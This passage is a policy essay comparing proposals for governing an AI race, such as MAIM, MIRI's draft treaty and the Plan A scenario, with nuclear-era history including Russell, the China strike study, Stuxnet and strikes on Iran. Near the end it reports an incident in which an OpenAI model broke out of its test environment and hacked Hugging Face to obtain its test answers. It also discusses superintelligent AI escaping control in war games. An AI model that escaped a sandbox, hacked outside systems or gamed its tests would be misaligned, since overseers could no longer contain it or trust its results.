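Perkins finds no evidence that Russell ever held the first position. In September 1945 Russell described an American war on Russia as "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". His public statements from 1945 to 1947 fit the second. In December 1947, for example, he imagined a Western alliance telling Russia to join or face war, and added, "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce." He became less hopeful after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In May 1948 he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still supported the threat.

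Russell caused himself the most trouble at Westminster School in London that November, when he said that war before the Soviets had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, and that submission was unthinkable. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, but he denied that he had made one. Perkins points out that Russell was answering a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war.

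Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's policy. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks he proposed a threat meant to prevent war. Perkins seems right that the condition matters, but Russell's own statements gave his critics ample evidence. In an October 1945 article that Blitz quotes, he wrote that if the Soviets refused to join a world confederation, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Many contemporaries ignored the condition too. According to the Russell scholar Andrew Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his views on "the desirability of a preventive war".

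*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore misdescribes Russell's position, but his actual position is closer to MAIM than the one the paper describes. Both use the threat of force to make a rival accept limits, in the expectation that the rival will give way. Russell's change of mind is a reason to be wary of such threats, because within three years he went from expecting his threat to bring peace to expecting it to bring war, though the threat had hardly changed.

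He also held no office, so his case shows only that an intelligent person could propose such a thing. He wanted the country with the bomb to threaten the country without it, whereas MAIM depends on lagging countries being able to threaten the leading one.

### The official rejection of preventive war

Some people closer to power went further than Russell. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* names the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American government on weapons, as a prominent advocate of a first strike. Life magazine later quoted him as saying that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, "why not today?"

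In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in a radio address that September, and Eisenhower's national security policy of January 1955 also rejected it.

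The United States rejected preventive war partly because it doubted that it could win easily. NSC 68, the government report of April 1950, said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that atomic bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. War planners had expressed the same doubt about bombing a year earlier. A government that thought it could easily disable a rival's AI project with a cyberattack might decide differently.

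### The American study of a strike on China

In the early 1960s the United States had a vast nuclear arsenal and China had no bomb. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows that American officials made contingency plans for air attacks on Chinese nuclear sites and discussed a commando raid from Taiwan. Kennedy once mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. He also hoped the Soviet Union would help, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned him down.

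The State Department then studied the idea systematically. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, found several problems:

- A strike would delay the Chinese programme by four to five years at most.
- American intelligence could not be sure that it had found every important site.
- To stop China for longer, the United States would have to destroy its laboratories and probably kill its scientists as well.
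- Once China had rebuilt, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse circumstances.

He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He thought covert action would be the easiest option politically, but doubted it was technically feasible.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They still wanted to ask the Soviets about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

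The test showed that the Americans had misjudged their targets. They had expected a plutonium bomb and believed that China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou. According to Burr and Richelson, Baotou had a nuclear fuel factory, and the Chinese were building their reactor elsewhere. The first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had listed as incomplete. By August 1964 Lanzhou had made enough for the test, so an attack on both sites that summer might have come too late to prevent it.

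The China case supports a modest version of what Hendrycks and colleagues say. The US government, alarmed by China's progress, seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme. But it held back, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, since China behaved cautiously once it had the bomb.

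MAIM's defenders can reply, perhaps correctly, that a Chinese bomb was tolerable and a rival's superintelligence would not be. But Kennedy also thought the Chinese bomb intolerable, and he died before Johnson finished the analysis that suggested otherwise. Chinese officials who studied American AI as carefully as Johnson studied the Chinese bomb might or might not become less alarmed.

### Stuxnet

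Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert damage to an AI training run with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Soon after the worm's discovery in 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet could be the cause, because Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers.

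Plausible estimates of how long the US cyberattacks delayed Iran range from no time at all to two years. The US government estimated a delay of eighteen months to two years. A report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by Albright, found that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, as quoted in the Iran Times. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the worm may even have benefited Iran overall.

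By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It removed about two-thirds of them under the 2015 nuclear agreement, roughly twelve times as many as Stuxnet probably broke. Sabotage may have made Iran more willing to negotiate, but economic sanctions probably mattered more.

Stuxnet is still the best precedent in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because it shows that a state can damage a heavily guarded facility without starting a war. Even a short delay could matter more in AI, where eighteen months is more than twice the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones in recent years. Since training runs often go wrong on their own, developers might not notice an attack.

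An attack doesn't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for bad luck. According to a report quoted by the Iran Times, the Iranians were unlikely to know why their centrifuges were breaking. Iran kept building centrifuges after it learned of the Stuxnet worm. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, which would require governments to publicize a capability whose methods work best in secret.

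### Iraq in 1981 and Iran since 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not discuss the most famous attack on a nuclear programme, Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. The raid destroyed the French-built reactor before it began operating and killed about a dozen people. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Iraq was approaching the ability to build a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the work, and UN inspectors then dismantled the programme. On this account, the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb but also strengthened Iraq's intention to build one.

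Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. These strikes did far more physical damage than Stuxnet. In September 2025, Iran International reported an assessment by Albright's institute that the strikes had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three enrichment sites. The institute saw "no identifiable route" for Iran to produce weapon-grade uranium at those plants.

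But before the strikes, Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent purity, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stopped visiting the bombed sites in June for their own safety, and Iran later suspended cooperation. In November the agency still believed that the uranium had not left those sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025). That month the agency's board urged Iran to restore full inspections. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume them, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

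By February 2026 the IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. After three months of war, the agency had made no major change to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). All Israel News, citing Bloomberg, reported that the agency's concerns might be greater than before the first strikes.

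The attacks on Iran therefore raise a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help governments obtain inspections, but in Iran the attacks led to the loss of existing inspections. The attackers destroyed the visible machinery but lost track of the most important material, 440 kilograms of uranium. An attacker who destroyed a data centre could have the same trouble, because copies of a trained AI model would be much easier to hide than the uranium.

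### The ABM Treaty, Open Skies and missile sites

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and a 1974 agreement reduced this to one. Both governments feared that a country with good defences might think it could strike first and survive the response, so they agreed to leave most of their own cities undefended. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will bury or fortify the largest AI data centres.

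The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, but it left their cities exposed while each side went on protecting its weapons in hardened silos and submarines. The single American defence site, in North Dakota, protected a missile field. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would do nearly the opposite by exposing the AI projects that rivals fear. A closer precedent would be a treaty requiring both sides to leave their missiles unprotected, but the United States and the Soviet Union never signed one.

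The superpowers also had limited confidence in missile defences, so neither gave up much by signing the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller countries. Burr and Richelson note that American officials had earlier used a future Chinese missile threat to justify missile defences, after deciding not to attack China.

The Open Skies Treaty is a weaker precedent. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for the transparency that threats of sabotage could produce. Eisenhower first proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. Governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War. They agreed to it when they felt less threatened, so it is weak evidence that threats produce openness. The United States left in 2020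 and Russia in 2021, as relations worsened.

The superpowers put many missile silos in remote places, such as the plains of Montana and North Dakota. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "city avoidance", but nuclear strategists generally use the term for a policy of not aiming at cities. The practice was less consistent than the paper suggests. The United States placed 18 of its largest missiles around Tucson, Arizona, and both superpowers kept important command centres in their capitals.

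The advice to build data centres away from cities is still sound, and it might protect civilians better than it does with missile silos. An attack on silos would probably require nuclear explosions at ground level, whose fallout could reach distant cities. An attacker could disable a remote data centre with ordinary explosives, or by cutting its power, and kill few people or none. But many large data centres already stand near cities, including the world's biggest cluster, outside Washington.

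### Which countries attacked which

| Programme | Attacker or possible attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | United States | No attack; the Soviet Union tested a bomb |
| China, 1963–1964 | United States | Officials studied a strike and dropped it; China tested a bomb |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Israel destroyed a reactor; Iraq began a secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Israel destroyed a reactor; Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
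| Iran, about 2009–2010 | United States and Israel, by most accounts | Disputed delay of up to two years |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Israel and United States | Attackers destroyed centrifuges; inspectors lost track of the uranium |

During the atomic monopoly, neither superpower attacked the other's programme. The United States had few bombs and knew little about Soviet plants, and Stalin had no means of stopping American production. Since then, Iraq, Syria and Iran have suffered preventive attacks from stronger opponents, and none of the three had nuclear weapons. (Iran also bombed Osirak in 1980, without much effect, but the two countries were already at war.)

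In August 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting along their border. This was probably the closest that one nuclear power came to attacking another's programme. Burr and Richelson are unsure whether Moscow meant to act, and no attack followed.

These cases offer some support for the threat of an American or Israeli attack on a weaker country's AI project, but much less for the threat MAIM most depends on, a Chinese attack on the project of a richer country with more nuclear weapons. Great powers may have sabotaged one another's nuclear programmes and kept it secret, but sabotage kept that secret would not help deterrence either.

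### Is MAIM closer to preventive attack than to MAD?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear powers came to accept that any bold attempt at dominance "risked drawing a preemptive strike". This describes MAD poorly, because MAD depends partly on forces that can survive an attack and strike back, as the Modern War Institute article notes. A government whose submarines are safe can wait when a warning looks doubtful, because it can still respond after an attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long has no later chance to respond, and fear of losing the chance to act is the classic motive for preventive war.

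Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a form of deterrence, not advocating bombing anyone's AI facilities, just as Cold War analysts could describe MAD without advocating nuclear war. This is fair as a statement of their intentions, but the two forms of deterrence fail differently. When MAD fails, someone has already launched a nuclear attack, whereas when MAIM fails, the country that made the threat has to attack first or admit that it was bluffing. Russell acknowledged this about his own proposal when he told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

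In Perkins's terms, MAIM is a conditional threat of preventive attack that is expected to make the other side give way. The objection is therefore right about the kind of policy MAIM is, but it doesn't prove the policy unwise, since a threat that works may never lead to an attack.

The best reply is that AI projects are easier to disrupt than nuclear programmes, and with far fewer deaths. The Dialogue Review article imagines an American first strike in the late 1940s that destroyed 20 Soviet cities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that spies could disrupt an AI project by breaking into employees' phones and then corrupting the training data or shutting down the cooling. They estimate that building underground to escape missiles would take a developer three to five times as long. A threat to disrupt an AI project is therefore easier to believe than a threat to bomb Moscow over a reactor would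 have been.

This answers much of the moral objection to preventive war, but sabotage could also kill people outside the data centre by starting a war. If an act of sabotage killed nobody directly but had a 2 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 2 million deaths. That is not far short of the 2.7 million that American planners thought atomic attacks on Soviet cities might cause in 1949. If covert methods cut the chance of war to 0.1 percent, the expected toll would fall to 100,000, which a government might accept if it believed that a rival's superintelligence threatened everyone. The case for sabotage therefore depends on keeping escalation limited. Escalation after Stuxnet was limited, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

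## Proposals to share control instead of keeping a lead

Some writers think the leading country should trade its lead for shared control over the most dangerous AI projects, including its own. The United States offered a similar trade in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Anyone who proposes another has to explain how inspection would work, whether a great power could veto its own punishment, who would give something up first, and how to deal with secret projects.

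### The "Baruch Plan for AI"

Guerreschi, whose campaign blames the veto for the failure of 1946, wants a constituent assembly to draft an AI treaty, following the process that produced the US Constitution. Five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for the convention that wrote the Constitution, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

The campaign's 2024 plan has four steps:

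1. At meetings in Geneva, as few as seven states from different parts of the world agree on the assembly's task and on how to elect it.
2. They invite all other states, but the United States and China may join only together.
3. The assembly decides without vetoes. Richer, more populous and more powerful states get extra votes until poorer countries catch up in literacy and internet access.
4. The assembly sets up an authority over dangerous AI and a shared laboratory, at a cost of at least $15 billion. States that join early get special economic benefits.

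Under the rule on joint entry, neither superpower would have to accept limits while the other stayed free of them. But either could keep the other out by refusing to join, which restores the veto that Guerreschi wants to avoid. The American precedent doesn't help much. The last holdout was tiny Rhode Island, which ratified after the Senate voted to cut off its trade, whereas the holdouts from an AI assembly could be the two strongest countries in the world. Guerreschi also cites the International Criminal Court, which campaign groups and small states promoted and 124 countries joined, though the United States, China and Russia are not members.

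Guerreschi hopes early members such as Taiwan and the Netherlands could use their place in the chip supply chain to get the superpowers to join. They have leverage, but Taiwan could hardly use that leverage against the country that protects it. The shared laboratory would also research superintelligence in case it had to develop it first, so the new institution might end up joining the race.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

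In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a halt that would begin with the United States and China. They think it might have to last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve in writing. People could keep using existing models.

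Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit on training and about two years to reach the upper one.

The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If a dangerous AI takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, a developer could train it within the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after a little over four years of such progress. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

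The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council, and either country could veto its decisions. In 1946 a veto would have protected a violator from punishment. This draft bans large training runs unless both countries agree to an exception, so a veto would usually prevent AI development. A veto could still shield a council member accused of cheating, so the draft relies on each country to check and enforce compliance separately, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the other's project. Acheson and Lippmann pointed to this remedy in 1946.

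By contrast, a closely related treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website proposes a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and decides by majority, with one vote each. Majority voting is closer to what Baruch wanted, but it probably also makes the treaty harder for Washington or Beijing to accept.

Both countries would register their chips at the same time, so neither would have to disclose first. The sacrifice would still be unequal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

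### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new scenario "Plan A" because it recommends it, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the group's announcement.

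The plan works like this:

1. Both countries declare their computing facilities and pause new training runs while they negotiate.
2. Training resumes, but companies must publish their methods and what they do in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private, and so do the finished models themselves.
3. Companies in many countries use the published methods to catch up.
4. Governments forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, but companies keep adding chips. In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and development pauses there while AI systems help work out how to control their successors.
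5. Superintelligence follows in about 2040, or later if the problem of control remains unsolved.

The proposal includes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the deal collapses. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them, though the owner would presumably destroy its chips first. New chips could also be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. This is a negotiated form of MAIM, with the targets placed abroad so that destroying them is less likely to start a war.

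The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, calls the algorithms a serious concession to China in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). But the terms also protect the United States if the deal fails. By 2040 it would have a little under twice China's computing power. Each country would also keep as many chips as it had before the deal in a reserve the other could not reach, and the American reserve would be ten times as large as the Chinese one. A Chinese official might compare this to the "hidden U.S. veto" of 1946, since the United States could again leave the deal and still be well ahead, though this time China would keep the algorithms.

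In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and no council has power over governments. If other countries see something dangerous, they object or make threats. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, so the two presidents bargain until both countries ban such AI.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure and that even this loose bargaining would improve on the present situation. Both points are probably right, but any formal procedure would need rules on who can outvote whom, and Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on that.

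| Problem in 1946 | "Baruch Plan for AI" | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | For the assembly to decide | American and Chinese inspectors at declared sites | Mutual audits and public research records |
| Punishment and the veto | Weighted votes, no veto | Vetoes on the council, separate enforcement | Bargaining, backed by the power to destroy chips |
| Order of concessions | Superpowers join together | Both register chips within 120 days | Both declare chips and pause; the US then shares its algorithms |
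| Secret projects | For the assembly to decide | Chip tracing, a research ban and whistleblowers | Chip tracing, with open projects kept far ahead |

### Chips compared with uranium

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium, in deposits nobody had fully mapped | Advanced chips from a few factories |
| Main sites | Reactors and enrichment plants, often secret | Large data centres, hard to hide |
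| Ambiguous activity | A reactor can make power or bomb material | A data centre can serve customers or train a new model |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls about threefold a year |
| Finished product | A bomb | A file that anyone can copy |

The first two rows favour an AI agreement. In 1946 nobody could have given inspectors a complete list of the world's uranium. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports its authors' estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, mainly by finding the largest data centres and following sales records. Disclosure would also harm China less than it would have harmed Stalin, because intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are.

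Inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo thinks it would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until the chips have reliable built-in controls.

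Chip smuggling might make an agreement harder to reach. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that they aren't in a secret project, even if it is honest. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them. Amodei's strategy depends on those controls, and if chips are smuggled past them, they could make a later agreement less likely as well as fail to preserve the lead.

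The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. A government that hid uranium in 1946 could make only a limited number of bombs from it, whereas hidden chips become more useful every year as algorithms improve. A stolen or secretly trained model could also be copied to many places before inspectors knew it existed.

### Breakout and hidden projects

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between near-equals because either side could break out of it and win. MIRI and Plan A both take this risk seriously but propose different remedies.

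Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place could allow a fast breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories might give the world a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI they already use. They propose instead to keep the chips where inspectors can monitor them and governments can disable them.

Plan A makes the problem worse by adding chips. Tom Davidson calculates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026) that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, as long as the warning that had worried Baruch, would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

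The plan therefore depends on governments being willing to destroy the data centres very quickly, and Davidson doubts they would be. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. By the late 2030s it would also have to attack factories and robots, or the United States could soon replace the chips. That would mean destroying most of both economies. Kokotajlo answers that the damage is deliberately severe, to stop governments from using the threat over a tariff, and that they would accept it to prevent something worse. But he accepts that if the danger looked moderate, the other countries might let the cheater go ahead and hope for the best.

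Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies before anyone could intervene. His other suggestion, to freeze the number of chips at first and let the software improve slowly, seems better because a breakout would then be less explosive. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but points out that governments can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

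Hidden projects are a slower danger. By the team's rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that took a year on all of a country's chips would take about nineteen years on the 1.5 percent that inspectors might miss. Alexander reports an estimate of more than a decade. But if the explosion took only a month on all the chips, it would take about nineteen months on the hidden ones. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of such projects.

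Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could succeed should worry even more about the large ones running today. This is persuasive as a comparison with the present race, but it is less reassuring about the agreement, because the large projects would be holding back while the hidden one continued.

MIRI's proposed halt would avoid adding chips and is meant to stop algorithms from improving, but it might have to last for decades. Plan A expresses doubt that it could. It notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms broke down after about thirty years, and it favors reaching superintelligence under a working agreement over reaching it in a race after a failed one.

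### The danger of a powerful controller

A body strong enough to stop superintelligence could abuse its power. MIRI's draft agreement would concentrate chips in monitored facilities, track researchers and give two governments the final say over everyone's AI. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They also suggest narrow legal powers and joint controls as safeguards. Their answer is stronger for people in the United States and China than for people elsewhere, whose governments would have no vote on the agreement's council unless the two superpowers admitted them.

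Plan A spreads AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how companies train their models. But its monitoring could expose what people do with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan caps fully private use, in which companies keep no record of conversations, at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The cap on use without that privacy is a million times higher. If people do most of their work through AI, governments could watch nearly all of it.

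A co-author of the plan replied that surveillance would be worse after a race, and that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A larger share would remove part of the problem, but either government could drop the privacy rules without the other's permission, and both might prefer to.

### What could persuade the leader

Kokotajlo thinks the United States is more likely than China to refuse a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

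He offers an American president three reasons to agree: the AI might escape control, someone at home might use it to become dictator, and frightened rivals might start a war. The first reason hardly applied to the atomic bomb. The second hardly did either, because a bomb isn't much use in a power struggle at home. He cites an incident as evidence that control is already failing, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test.

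How persuasive these reasons are depends on what the president already believes. Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. A president who shared those estimates should take the deal. One who thought racing carried only a 10 percent risk might consider Plan A more dangerous, though they would probably also put its risk lower than Kokotajlo does.

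The shorter the American lead, the less the United States gives up by sharing control, but the less reason China has to sign an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, so its leaders may not feel that they are losing. Fear of losing control of AI is the motive most likely to move both governments to sign.

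That fear may come too late. In some of the roughly one hundred war games Kokotajlo's group has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down their AI, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Kokotajlo still takes some comfort from how fast enemies can become partners, as the Americans and Soviets did after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. He thinks their wartime staff work, with constant contact and little trust, is a better model for an AI deal than a treaty that officials sign and take home. But that alliance had an undeniable common enemy, and it broke down soon after that enemy was defeated.

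Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies. For example, it could require them to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He thinks China would gain little because it copies so much from American companies that it would slow down too. Washington would then ask China to match the limits. A small, reversible first step like this would let Washington test whether China would respond without giving up much.

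### Pausing after one side has won

If no agreement comes in time, one country or coalition might gain a monopoly on military force, with AI that could disarm everyone else. Some argue that it should stop advancing AI at that point, since without a rival it could pause well short of superintelligence, perhaps for generations. Large numbers of AI systems at about the level of human experts might be enough to keep the peace and prevent secret projects. People would have to trust them with that fairly narrow job, which is easier than trusting a superintelligence to design successors that nobody understands. Supporters of this argument would rather pause earlier and see a pause after the monopoly as a fallback.

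A monopoly on force would settle the 1946 disputes over inspection and the veto, because nobody could refuse inspection and only the winner would have a veto. Other countries would share control only if the winner let them.

The atomic monopoly is weak evidence on whether the winner of an AI race would stop building more powerful systems. The United States had the only bombs, but it was far from having a monopoly on force, because it could not inspect the Soviet Union or disarm its army. It kept building bombs throughout, and could cite its rival to justify each increase. A country with no rival left would lose that justification, but its companies would still profit from better AI and its leaders might still want more power. Any government in today's race can promise to pause after it wins, but the promise requires nothing of it before then, and nobody could enforce it afterwards.
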